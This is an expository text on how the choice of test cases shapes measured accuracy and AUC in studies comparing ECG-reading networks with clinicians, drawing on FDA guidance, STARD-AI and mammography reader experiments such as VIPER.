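A random sample of positives contains mostly mild cases if most patients have mild disease. Investigators who want to know how accuracy depends on severity can divide the patients into groups by severity and take the same number from each. For their reader study, Lin and colleagues sorted the test ECGs into five bands by measured potassium, from 2.5 milliequivalents per liter or less to 6.5 or more, and took 60 from each, 300 in all.

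A single sampling fraction for all the positives is not enough here, because patients with severely high potassium were much more likely to be chosen than those with mildly high potassium. Investigators need to record the fraction for each band, which requires reporting how many ECGs the band contained before sampling. Lin and colleagues left out the predictive values for the 300 ECGs because the sampling had changed the prevalence. With the five fractions, readers could estimate those values.

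Taking equal numbers of ECGs from each potassium band also changes the mix of negatives. When the task is to detect high potassium, the negatives are the 180 ECGs from the three lower bands. Of these, 120 (two thirds) came from patients with low potassium, compared with about 23% in the full test set.

The chest-pain study balanced its cases by diagnosis instead of severity. Its 1,188 emergency patients had either a normal ECG or one of four conditions: STEMI or NSTEMI (two kinds of heart attack that differ in their effect on the ECG's ST segment), unstable angina (in which the heart muscle is short of blood), or aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). The researchers describe the 550 ECGs the physicians read as roughly balanced across these categories.

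The physicians' reported percentages suggest a different split. They fit exactly if there were 46 ECGs with STEMI, 86 with NSTEMI, 61 with unstable angina and 82 with aortic dissection, each group matched with an equal number of normal ECGs. That makes 550 in total, but 275 of them would have to be normal, and the whole study had only 265 normal ECGs. If this reconstruction is right, the physicians must have read some normal ECGs more than once.

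The network was tested on the same numbers of positives as the physicians, but with 79 normal ECGs for each condition, so their accuracies come from sets with different prevalence. For unstable angina, the network was right 68.6% of the time and the physicians 79.5% and 83.6%. With equal numbers of positives and normals, the network's sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of 70.5%. The physicians would still be more accurate, but the gap would be about two points smaller. Making this small correction requires the counts for each group.

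### Healthy controls

The negatives in the chest-pain study were also healthy, or at least looked healthy on the ECG. In this design, investigators choose the positives by diagnosis and the negatives by the absence of any relevant abnormality. Such negatives are easy to find, and there is little doubt about their status. But a doctor in an emergency department has to distinguish a heart attack from a torn aorta, and the study did not test this because the researchers compared each condition only with normal ECGs.

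The controls were also younger than the patients. In the test set, people with normal ECGs were 45 years old on average, and those with unstable angina were 66. If ages in both groups are roughly normally distributed, ranking people by age alone would give an AUC of about 0.86, higher than the network's 0.827. A fairly high AUC on this set is therefore weak evidence that a network can recognize unstable angina, although the network never received the patients' ages and this comparison doesn't show that it was detecting age.

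When a study uses healthy controls, the sampling probabilities are often impossible to recover. If the positives come from a cardiology ward and the negatives from a check-up clinic, they were not drawn from a single group of patients. If both come from one hospital's records, the investigators should report how many negatives they excluded because of other diseases. Those patients had a sampling probability of zero, so reweighting the sample cannot correct for their absence.

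### Difficult cases

Investigators can also make a set harder than ordinary practice, for example by choosing negatives with another heart disease that produces a similar ECG. In the digoxin study, 69% of the positives had atrial fibrillation, for which doctors often prescribe the drug, compared with 7% of the negatives. At that rate, about four of the 52 negatives in the competition would have had it. On the full validation set, the network wrongly flagged 13.7% of negatives with atrial fibrillation and 2.6% of those without. Drawing all 52 negatives from patients with atrial fibrillation would have made the test harder and closer to the decision a doctor faces when a patient takes digoxin.

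This kind of selection uses a diagnosis that exists independently of the study, so investigators can count the eligible patients with and without atrial fibrillation and record a fraction for each group. Goh and colleagues report a comparable breakdown of their 250 women without cancer, 24 of whom had findings that were suspicious enough to biopsy but proved benign.

Results are much harder to interpret when someone chose the cases because they seemed difficult, since the choice depends on that person's judgment and there may be no selection probability to record. The worst basis for the choice is how the network performed. Suppose that a network and a cardiologist each miss 20% of positives and that their mistakes are unrelated. On a set of positives that the network missed, its sensitivity would be zero and the cardiologist's would still be 80%. Choosing positives that doctors missed in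 the clinic would instead favor the network.

### What regulators and reporting rules ask for

The FDA guidance on reader studies describes a field test under real clinical conditions as one option. Because such a test could require too many patients when a disease is very rare, the guidance allows an enriched set of past cases as a possible substitute. It advises investigators to weigh the amount of enrichment against the bias it introduces. It also accepts a stress test, as long as the difficult cases belong to the population for which the software is intended. The guidance gives the example of adding small polyps to a test of software that looks for colon polyps of all sizes. It recommends against choosing cases based on the software's performance.

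The FDA also asks for the details needed to judge the selection: the inclusion and exclusion criteria, the numbers of diseased and normal cases, their distribution by disease stage and accompanying illness, and a comparison with the target population. It does not explicitly ask for sampling fractions. The guidance is not binding, and it covers software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images, so ECG studies fall outside its scope, although its reasoning also applies to them.

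The FDA discourages developers from testing each new version of a network on the same cases, which can gradually tune the network to them. This advice is especially relevant to rare conditions, because developers with only a handful of positives will be tempted to reuse them. For developers who reuse cases anyway, the FDA suggests drawing them at random from a growing database, limiting how often any case can be used, and keeping the people who build the software away from the test data.

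Reporting guidelines have the narrower aim of making authors describe what they did. The main one for diagnostic tests, STARD, includes an item on whether investigators recruited patients consecutively, at random or by convenience. A version for artificial intelligence appeared in September 2025, listed in the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026), it keeps the core principles of STARD and puts new emphasis on where datasets came from, how people labeled them and whether the researchers tested the system on outside data. The Glasgow X-ray researchers followed STARD-AI.

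Authors often don't report how they selected their cases. When *Clinical Applications of Virtual and Augmented Reality in Radiology* (2025) scored 15 studies against STARD, only eight gave details of how they recruited patients. Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed 51 reader studies and found that 34 selected cases by criteria beyond the disease itself, including 11 that picked difficult cases and four that raised the prevalence. Only 18 of the 34 explicitly stated how they made the selection.

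These omissions carry over into summaries of the field. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, a meta-analysis published in September 2026, accepted both studies that followed a defined group of patients and studies that collected positives and negatives separately. Anyone who wants to apply a pooled accuracy figure to ordinary patients has to check the individual papers to see which design each one used.

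## Why the choice of cases changes the AUC

Enrichment can leave a network's AUC unchanged or move it by more than a tenth, depending on which patients the investigators add. Adding more positive cases of the same kind does not change the AUC on average, but adding easier or harder ones does. A simple formula gives the size of the change.

### Why prevalence alone has no effect

In the nine-ECG example, the positive ECG scored higher in 16.5 of the 20 pairs, counting the tie as half, so the AUC was 0.825. Copying every negative 100 times didn't change the AUC, and copying the positives doesn't either. With two copies of each positive, the positive ECG scores higher in 33 of 40 pairs, which is again 0.825.

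The general proof is short. Let *W* be the number of wins among *n*₁ positives and *n*₀ negatives. If we make *k* copies of every positive and *m* copies of every negative, each original pair becomes *km* identical pairs:

AUC = *kmW* / (*km* × *n*₁*n*₀) = *W* / (*n*₁*n*₀)

In practice, investigators add new patients rather than copies of existing ones, so the AUC will move a little by chance. But its expected value stays the same if they draw the new patients at random from the same pool as the old ones. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, likewise describe the AUC as invariant to base rates (prevalence).

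The proof assumes that each ECG's score doesn't depend on the other ECGs in the set. This is true for a fixed network but may not hold for people. The VIPER experiment tested whether it does by having radiologists read sets of mammograms with different disease prevalences.

### Mixing easy and hard cases

Most diseases range from mild to severe, and people without the disease range from healthy to very ill. Suppose we divide the positives into strata, such as early and advanced disease, and the negatives into strata, such as healthy people and patients with other heart conditions. Let *p*(*i*) be the share of positives in stratum *i*, and *q*(*j*) the share of negatives in stratum *j*. Let *A*(*i*,*j*) be the AUC for positives in stratum *i* against negatives in stratum *j*.

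Now pick one positive and one negative at random. Because we pick them separately, the chance of drawing a positive from *i* and a negative from *j* is *p*(*i*) × *q*(*j*). Given that draw, the positive has the higher score with probability *A*(*i*,*j*), counting ties as half. Adding up all the combinations gives the AUC of the whole set:

AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*(*i*) *q*(*j*) *A*(*i*,*j*)

Kallus and Zhou derive the same formula for groups such as men and women. The formula depends on the make-up of the positives and the make-up of the negatives, but not on the prevalence in the whole set.

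In the following invented example, a network and a cardiologist read two sets of ECGs. In the first set, 80% of the positives have advanced disease and 80% of the negatives are healthy. In the second, 30% of the positives have advanced disease and 40% of the negatives are healthy. The last two columns give each row's share of all pairs, such as 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%.

| Positive vs negative | Network's AUC | Cardiologist's AUC | Network's lead | Pairs in first set | Pairs in second set |
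|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced vs healthy | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 64% | 12% |
| Advanced vs otherwise ill | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 16% | 18% |
| Early vs healthy | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 16% | 28% |
| Early vs otherwise ill | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 4% | 42% |

The network's AUC on the first set is 0.64 × 0.98 + 0.16 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.85 + 0.04 × 0.68, or 0.934, and the cardiologist's is 0.877. On the second set, the AUCs are 0.803 and 0.706. The gap grows from 0.058 to 0.097, although neither has become better or worse at reading a particular ECG.

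Changing only the positives, to 30% advanced disease, widens the gap between the network and the cardiologist to 0.132, with AUCs of 0.860 and 0.729. Then replacing half of the healthy negatives with ill ones lowers both AUCs but narrows the gap to 0.097. In this example, healthy controls make the task easier for both but still favor the network, because it is much better than the cardiologist at telling early disease from good health. A set's difficulty alone is therefore not enough to predict which side it favors.

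### Whether the winner can change

The network's overall lead is a weighted average of its leads in the four rows, so in this example it must lie between 0.02 and 0.20, and no mixture of these strata could put the cardiologist ahead. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) state the general rule that, if the make-up of the positives and the make-up of the negatives can vary independently, one score is at least as good as another under every mixture only if it is at least as good for every pair of strata.

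Suppose the cardiologist had an AUC of 0.72 instead of 0.60 when distinguishing patients with early disease from otherwise ill patients. The network would still lead by 0.046 on the second set, but the cardiologist would lead on a set made up mostly of those two strata. Investigators could therefore reverse the study's result even if every patient they chose was representative of their stratum.

Published subgroup results usually don't contain enough information to rule this out. A paper might report separate AUCs for men and women, which compare sick men with healthy men and sick women with healthy women. The AUC of the whole group also depends on how sick men rank against healthy women, and sick women against healthy men. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) describes the AUC as "not additive over disjoint subsets of data." Kallus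 and Zhou calculated all four comparisons for a heart-risk score in data from the Framingham study. The AUC was 0.768 within each sex, but men with heart disease outranked women without it 79.5% of the time, while women with heart disease outranked men without it 73.7% of the time.

A method can even win within every group and lose overall. Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for such reversals among 35 methods of predicting whether a language model's answer is wrong, using answers to four sets of questions. In one half of the data, they found 239 comparisons in which one method won on all four sets. In 66 of these, the other method would win on some mixture of the sets. However, many reversals disappeared when the researchers graded the language model's answers differently. In a second test, on distorted photographs, one method won in all four families of distortion in 15 of 18 comparisons,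 and in all 15 it also won under every mixture of the families. Reversals can happen in a study that pools ECGs from several hospitals, but a network with a clear lead in each hospital will often still lead when the hospitals are pooled.

### The spectrum effect

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test can look more accurate than it is if a study doesn't include a broad enough range of patients with and without the disease. Their examples were a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, which some cancers produce, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Both tests seemed promising at first but later disappointed, which Ransohoff and Feinstein thought better study design might have prevented.

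Many papers call this variation in accuracy "spectrum bias." Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect," because tests naturally perform differently in different groups. The mistake is to assume that accuracy measured in one group applies to another.

A simulation illustrates the effect. Each person has a true value on some scale, such as blood sugar, and has the disease if that value is 7 or more. The test measures the value with some error. People whose values are far from 7 almost always get the right result, while people whose values are close to it often get the wrong one, so the test's accuracy depends on how many people are near 7. In one simulated population, the values formed a single bell curve. In another, they formed two separate humps, as they might if investigators took patients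 from a hospital and controls from the community. When 20% of people had the disease, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% in the first population, and 98% and 99% in the second.

Adjusting for prevalence doesn't solve this problem. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection, which 10% of the doctor's patients with cold symptoms have. The test had a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study of clinic patients and separately chosen controls, but a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92% in a study of the general population. At 10% prevalence, the positive predictive value is 78% using the first study's figures and 50% using the second's. A doctor who relied on the first study would be badly misled even after adjusting correctly for prevalence.

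Large reviews of published research also suggest that the choice of cases affects measured accuracy. They compare studies by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Across 218 test evaluations, those that recruited patients and controls separately had a ratio about three times as high as those that used an ordinary clinical population (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). For a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, tripling the ratio is equivalent to raising both to 87%. A later review of 487 studies found a ratio nearly five times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but only five studies had that design, and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.

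### Why accuracy often follows prevalence anyway

*Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, by Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig, is consistent with the proof that prevalence alone has no effect, despite its title, because it describes real clinics, where prevalence rarely changes alone. Places with more disease often have more severe disease. Family doctors send only some patients to specialists, which changes both how many of the specialists' patients are ill and how ill they are. Leeflang and colleagues therefore recommend treating a difference in prevalence between two studies as a sign that their patients or methods may differ too.

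Errors in the reference standard can also make the measured AUC depend on prevalence. Suppose a network has an AUC of 0.90 for the true disease, and the reference standard has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, with errors unrelated to the network's scores. If half of the patients have the disease, 95% of those labeled positive truly have it, and the measured AUC is 0.86. If only 3% have the disease, 37% of those labeled positive truly have it, and the measured AUC is 0.65.

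Enriching the sample with more labeled positives drawn at random from the second group doesn't fix this, because 63% of the new ones will also be mislabeled and the AUC will stay at about 0.65.

### One network, seven groups of patients

Ding and colleagues tested MyoECG on seven groups without retraining the network or adjusting it to each group, so their study is close to a natural experiment on case-mix. The table gives the prevalence of cardiomyopathy and the share of the negatives who had ischemic heart disease, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood.

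| Group | Prevalence | Ischemic disease among negatives | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank volunteers | 0.2% | 7% | 0.808 (0.741–0.866) |
| MIMIC, a US hospital database | 0.9% | 7% | 0.836 (0.826–0.846) |
| Harvard–Emory ECG Database | 2.4% | 8% | 0.819 (0.816–0.821) |
| Fuwai Central China hospital | 35.1% | 56% | 0.800 (0.766–0.830) |
| Sir Run Run Shaw Hospital | 48.5% | 51% | 0.811 (0.790–0.831) |
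| Zhejiang University, First Hospital | 53.6% | Relatively healthy controls | 0.974 (0.970–0.978) |
| Zhejiang University, Second Hospital | 54.7% | Relatively healthy controls | 0.958 (0.939–0.974) |

Ding and colleagues attribute the two high AUCs to the healthy controls, which created "a cleaner ECG contrast." They think the lower AUCs are probably a better guide to routine practice. They suggest a similar explanation for the network's lower AUCs in older patients, since people without cardiomyopathy also develop other heart disease and ECG changes as they age.

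The mixture formula gives a rough check on this explanation. In UK Biobank, at least 64% of the people without cardiomyopathy had none of the seven other conditions the researchers counted, which included high blood pressure. Suppose the network could distinguish cardiomyopathy from these healthier people as well as it did at Zhejiang's First Hospital, with an AUC of 0.974. For the overall AUC to be 0.808, its AUC against the other 36% would have to be 0.51, barely better than chance. Even for an overall AUC of 0.866, the top of the interval, it would have to be only 0.67.

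So something besides the controls, such as mild disease among the volunteers or wrong labels, probably lowered the AUC in UK Biobank. If one in a thousand healthy people had the diagnosis recorded by mistake, about half of the 79 recorded cases would be false.

MyoECG's lead in AUC over two other networks also varied across the seven groups. It ranged from 0.020 to 0.062 over ST-MEM, the network that Ding and colleagues used as MyoECG's starting point, and from 0.007 to 0.030 over CardioNets, their earlier system. Testing on only one group could have given an estimate of the improvement three or four times as large as testing on another.

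### Changing only the positives

Hospitals differ in many ways besides case-mix, so a comparison within one hospital is more convincing. Vrudhula, Stern and colleagues (*Impact of Case and Control Selection on Training Artificial Intelligence Screening*, 2024) trained networks to recognize cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart muscle. They tested the networks on patients from one Los Angeles hospital, using two definitions of a positive case.

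One of the networks had an AUC of 0.702 when the positives were all patients with a diagnosis code for amyloidosis, and 0.844 when they were patients from the hospital's specialist amyloidosis clinic. On average, the networks' AUCs were 0.116 higher with the clinic patients. Vrudhula and colleagues think this is because the clinic's patients had later and more obvious disease. Screening is meant to find early cases, so they judged the networks mainly by the lower figures.

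Severity may not be the only reason. Amyloidosis can affect other organs, and only 686 of the 990 patients with a diagnosis code had evidence of heart involvement. Across the hospital's records, about 22% of the ECGs with a diagnosis code came from clinic patients. If the test set had the same proportion, the formula implies an AUC of about 0.66 for the other 78%, some of which may have come from patients whose hearts were not affected.

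The choice of negatives mattered even more for another network, which Vrudhula and colleagues trained to distinguish amyloidosis from other causes of a weakly pumping heart. Its AUC was 0.767 on test patients similar to those in training, but 0.467 on the hospital's general patients, where a patient without amyloidosis scored higher than one with it slightly more than half the time. Perhaps the network had learned to treat signs of a weak heart as evidence against amyloidosis, which would help when all the negatives have a weak heart but not when most of them don't.

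The AUC can also vary with what else the ECG shows. *Postdevelopment Performance and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiogram* reports an overall AUC of 0.84 for a different amyloidosis network. The AUC was above 0.90 for ECGs with low voltage or signs of an old heart attack, but 0.75 for those with signs of thickened heart muscle. Investigators could raise or lower this network's AUC considerably by including more ECGs with one pattern than another.

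### Choosing cases by one side's answers

Keeping only the positives that a network scored lowest reduces its AUC as well as its sensitivity. Suppose that in the nine-ECG example we keep all five negatives but only the two positives with the lowest network scores, 0.60 and 0.30. These positives score higher than the negatives in 6.5 of the 10 pairs, counting a tie as half, so the network's AUC falls from 0.825 to 0.65. If a cardiologist also had an AUC of 0.825 on all nine ECGs and made mistakes unrelated to the network's, we would expect the cardiologist's AUC to stay at 0.825 on the smaller set, 0.175 above the network's.

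Suppose a study uses the network's scores to select difficult ECGs. If those ECGs are also difficult for the cardiologist, both AUCs will fall, but the network's will usually fall further because the selection also picks up random errors in its scores.

It can be natural to select cases by the clinicians' answers. In the mortality study, Raghunath and colleagues reported their network's AUC on ECGs that a physician had interpreted as normal, which is a sensible way to find out whether the network detects something that physicians don't report. But these ECGs can't be used to compare the network fairly with physicians. They all have the same physician interpretation, so every pair is a tie and the interpretation has an AUC of exactly 0.5, even if it would help predict death among all patients.

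Selection can also happen before anyone plans a study. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with a heart disease and 800 without it, a doctor reads the ECGs and flags 60 of those with the disease and 80 of those without, for a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. Everyone flagged gets a heart scan, but only a quarter of the others do. Investigators who later build a test set from the scanned patients will have 70 with the disease, 60 of them flagged, and 260 without it, 80 of them flagged. On this set, a cardiologist who reads ECGs exactly as the doctor did will have a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 69%.

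Leeflang and colleagues call this verification bias. They also warn that excluding patients who are hard to classify will make a test seem more accurate. In an ECG study, removing recordings that the network's software rejects as unreadable could favor the network, particularly if a cardiologist could have read some of them.

Investigators can avoid most of these problems by selecting cases on something that neither the network's nor the clinicians' readings influence, such as a blood potassium level measured in every patient. If they select on a network's scores, they can correct the result by reweighting, provided that they record the sampling fraction for each range of scores and that no fraction is zero.

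### Differences that a network can exploit

A network can achieve a high AUC without detecting disease if hospitals supply positives and negatives in different proportions. Suppose that hospital A supplies 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives in a study, and hospital B supplies the rest. A network that recognizes only the hospital gives every ECG from A the same score, and every ECG from B the same lower score. It correctly ranks the 64% of positive-negative pairs in which the positive is from A and the negative is from B. Another 32% of pairs come from the same hospital, so they are ties and count as half. The network's AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16, or 0.80.

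A real network could use differences in recording equipment this way. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) examined 8,888 ECGs from two types of machine at one site. A classifier given the output of ECGFounder, a large general-purpose ECG network, could identify the machine with an AUC of 0.959. Age, sex and the diagnosis under study gave an AUC of only 0.750 for the same task. The machine was also strongly related to the diagnosis, with odds ratios of 11 to 12. An odds ratio of 11 would arise, for example, if one machine had recorded 77% of the positives and 23% of the negatives. Knowing the machine would then be enough to predict the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.77.

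The network may not be detecting the hardware itself. Hospitals replace machines over time, and adding the year of recording to age, sex and diagnosis raised the AUC for identifying the machine from 0.750 to 0.839. *PhysioTRACE* attributes the signal to a mixture of equipment, period and working practices. The problem also occurs outside ECGs, as *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) shows.

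Age and sex can have a similar effect. In the amyloidosis study, men accounted for 86% of the clinic patients' ECGs and 54% of the controls', so ranking every man above every woman would give an AUC of 0.66. A network can use this difference fully only if it can recognize a patient's sex, and ECGs contain some information about sex. In *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026), the best network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.705 from a single randomly chosen lead, whereas a network would normally have twelve leads.

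These differences usually help the network more than the cardiologists. A network can learn during training that men, or recordings from a certain machine, are more likely to be positive. Cardiologists may know that a disease is more common in men, but they can't easily tell a patient's sex from the tracing, and they have no reason to know which machine recorded more of the positives. The network benefits only if the test cases share the pattern in its training data. Testing it at a new hospital removes many shortcuts based on equipment, but not those based on age or sex, which may be related to the disease everywhere.

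One remedy is to match each positive with negatives of the same age and sex. Vrudhula and colleagues did this when training some of their networks and concluded that it helped, but their results are mixed. With positives defined by diagnosis code in both training and testing, the AUC on the hospital's general patients was 0.702 without matching and 0.698 with it. When they tested the same two networks on the clinic's patients, the AUC was 0.844 without matching and 0.861 with it.

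Matching can also remove differences that the disease itself causes. When Vrudhula and colleagues matched on the height of the QRS complex as well as age and sex, the AUC for patients with a diagnosis code fell to 0.636. Low voltage is a typical sign of amyloidosis, so the matching had removed part of what the network needed to learn. Matching the test cases this way would prevent both the cardiologists and the network from using low voltage to distinguish patients from controls.

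Even sensible matching changes the case-mix. In a test set matched on age and sex, the negatives are older and more often male than ordinary patients, and they probably have more heart disease. The AUC on that set measures how well the network distinguishes patients with the disease from similar people without it. If the network will screen everyone who has an ECG, investigators also need its AUC on an unmatched sample.

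## How readers behave when positives are common

Unlike a fixed network, a cardiologist may judge the same ECG differently depending on what else is in the set, because readers who expect half of the patients to be ill have good reason to treat a doubtful tracing differently than if they expected few. A prevalence effect is a change in readers' behavior caused by how common positives are, or by how common readers think they are. Most of the evidence on prevalence effects comes from radiology, not ECGs.

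### Why a rational reader lowers the threshold

Suppose a cardiologist notices a slightly abnormal T wave that is four times as common in patients with a disease as in those without it. The finding multiplies the odds of disease by four. If 2% of patients have the disease, the odds rise from 1:49 to 4:49, which is a probability of 7.5%. If half of patients have it, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%.

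Suppose also that the cardiologist considers a missed case four times as harmful as a false alarm. It then makes sense to call an ECG positive whenever the probability of disease is above 20%, where the two errors have equal expected harm (0.20 × 4 = 0.80 × 1). The cardiologist should therefore call the same T wave negative in the clinic and positive in a study with 50% prevalence.

In general, with *p* for prevalence, a reader who wants to minimize harm should call an ECG positive if

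likelihood ratio > (harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

The likelihood ratio is the frequency of a finding in positives divided by its frequency in negatives. In this example, the ratio needed to call an ECG positive falls from 12.25 at 2% prevalence to 0.25 at 50%. At 50%, the cardiologist should flag some ECGs that look more like those of healthy people than those of people with the condition.

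A lower threshold trades specificity for sensitivity, but it doesn't change the AUC if the reader still ranks the ECGs in the same order.

A network with a preset threshold does not adjust to how common positives are, so adding more positives of the same kind can move the clinicians' operating point but not the network's. However, a fixed threshold that suits an enriched set can produce far too many false alarms in a clinic until someone changes it.

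### The VIPER experiment

The most thorough test of these ideas is VIPER, a mammography experiment led by FDA scientists and described by Gallas, Chen and colleagues in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*. The FDA wanted to know whether small reader studies could replace very large clinical trials. The researchers took their images from one such trial, DMIST, which had enrolled 49,528 women to compare digital mammograms with film. They used only images from women with dense breasts, the group in which the trial had found digital clearly better.

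VIPER consisted of five reader studies with 20 radiologists in each. Some of the 43 radiologists took part in more than one study, but never with the same cases. Within each study, the researchers split the radiologists and the cases into four groups. Each radiologist read every case in one group twice, once on film and once on a screen, in sessions at least 27 days apart. In the study with the lowest prevalence, each radiologist read cases from an average of 18 women with cancer and 154 without.

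Three of the studies used "screening" negatives, mostly women in whom the trial's radiologists had found nothing suspicious. The other two used "challenge" negatives, almost all of them women the trial's radiologists had wanted to examine further. The researchers described the prevalence and the type of negatives to the readers but did not give exact counts. For each case, the reader first decided whether to recall the woman for more tests and then gave a finer rating of suspicion, which the researchers used to calculate the AUC.

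The table gives the average results on digital images.

| Negatives | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 10.6% | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Screening | 26.6% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Screening | 45.6% | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Challenge | 26.1% | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Challenge | 45.2% | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

As prevalence rose, the radiologists recalled a larger share of the women with cancer and of those without it, but their AUC hardly changed. The pattern was the same on film, where sensitivity on the screening sets rose from 0.69 to 0.77 and specificity fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while the AUC stayed between 0.73 and 0.74. The sensitivities and specificities have standard errors of 0.03 to 0.05, so no single shift is convincing. Their consistency is more persuasive, although the film and digital results come from the same readers and patients.

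The shifts were also much smaller than the theory predicts. The odds of cancer rise about sevenfold as prevalence increases from 10.6% to 45.6%. In a standard model, a reader's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in positives and negatives. With an AUC of 0.71, an ideal reader in this model would lower the threshold by about 2.5 standard deviations. The changes in sensitivity and specificity correspond to a shift of only about 0.2 standard deviations. The radiologists may have mostly kept their clinical habits, or they may have cared less about the balance of harms when no patient's care depended on the answer.

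Differences between radiologists were larger than the effect of prevalence. Across VIPER, their sensitivity ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 and specificity from below 0.1 to 0.8.

The contrast with the original trial is even greater. Among women with dense breasts, only 0.8% of whom had cancer, the trial's radiologists had a sensitivity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.91 on digital images. The case-mix can't explain all of this difference. In VIPER's lowest-prevalence study, each radiologist recalled about 60 of 154 women without cancer, but only about 17 of them had looked suspicious to the trial's radiologists. So the VIPER readers must have recalled at least 30% of the women the trial's radiologists had cleared. Prevalence may be part of the reason, but the VIPER radiologists also lacked earlier mammograms, and their decisions had no consequences.

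### Would VIPER's conclusion apply to a network?

Gallas and colleagues conclude that the AUC difference between digital and film was robust to changes in both prevalence and the mix of negatives. The AUC difference between a network and a cardiologist is probably also roughly robust to changes in prevalence, because a fixed network's expected AUC doesn't depend on prevalence and VIPER suggests that clinicians' AUCs don't depend on it much either. However, the lowest prevalence in VIPER was 10.6%, far above that of many conditions for which researchers have built ECG networks.

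Challenge negatives lowered the radiologists' AUC by 0.07 to 0.08 on digital images and by 0.05 to 0.06 on film. The drops were similar partly because the same radiologists looked for the same signs of cancer in both kinds of image, so a harmless shadow that resembled a tumor on one would often resemble a tumor on the other. A network and a cardiologist may misread ECGs from quite different patients, so the same challenge negatives could lower their AUCs by different amounts.

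This is a practical concern because the challenge negatives were included because radiologists had found those women's mammograms suspicious. If a network's errors were unrelated to the radiologists', these negatives would be no harder for it than others. Its AUC would then stay the same while the radiologists' fell, and the gap would change by the full 0.05 to 0.08.

In cardiology, the AUC of the MyoECG network was about 0.16 lower in the two hospitals where around half of the negatives had ischemic heart disease than in the two with relatively healthy controls. If the cardiologists' AUC had fallen by 0.07, as the radiologists' did in VIPER, the network's lead would have shrunk by about 0.09. This is only an illustration, because the cardiologists never read ECGs from the two hospitals where ischemic heart disease was common among the negatives.

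Even for digital and film, VIPER could have missed a moderate change in the difference between the two. At a prevalence of about 26%, the AUC for digital was 0.005 lower than for film with screening negatives and 0.024 lower with challenge negatives. If we treat the two studies as independent, the 95% interval for the change in this difference runs from about −0.08 to 0.04.

Agreement among reader studies also doesn't guarantee that their results will match those in the clinic. In the DMIST trial, digital scored 0.11 higher than film in women with dense breasts (0.78 against 0.68, with the difference calculated before rounding). But in all five VIPER studies, digital did slightly worse than film. Gallas and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in statistical analysis and image processing. They didn't have the trial's original processing software, and their monitors were not calibrated.

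### The same cases in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, used the same mammograms at two levels of prevalence, which ruled out case-mix as an explanation. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing an inserted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours, at a prevalence of 50%.

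The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session with 50% prevalence. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the later session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

The radiologists may have become better at distinguishing cancer from healthy tissue, as well as lowering their threshold. In the bell-curve model, lowering the threshold enough to cut misses from 30% to 12% would by itself have raised false alarms from 20% to about 42%, but they rose only to 27%. With 100 cases, this difference could be chance. Evans and colleagues point out that people searching for rare targets tend to stop looking sooner, which would reduce accuracy in the clinic. They also acknowledge that the radiologists knew the later session was an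 experiment, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence.

In another mammography study, *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) found the opposite difference in overall performance. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, the radiologists had done significantly better in the clinic, and their results there had varied less from person to person. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011) report in *Systematic review* that both sensitivity and specificity were higher in the clinic, and that an earlier study of 27 mammographers had found the same.

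This is known as the laboratory effect, and it is separate from the prevalence effect because a change of threshold alone can't raise both sensitivity and specificity. Boone and colleagues suggest that readers may try less hard when nothing depends on their answers, or get tired from reading many cases outside working hours. They may also lack the clinical information they normally have. A fixed network doesn't have these problems, so a reader study could exaggerate its lead over clinicians. But the results of Evans and colleagues suggest the opposite, at least for sensitivity, so investigators have no standard correction to apply.

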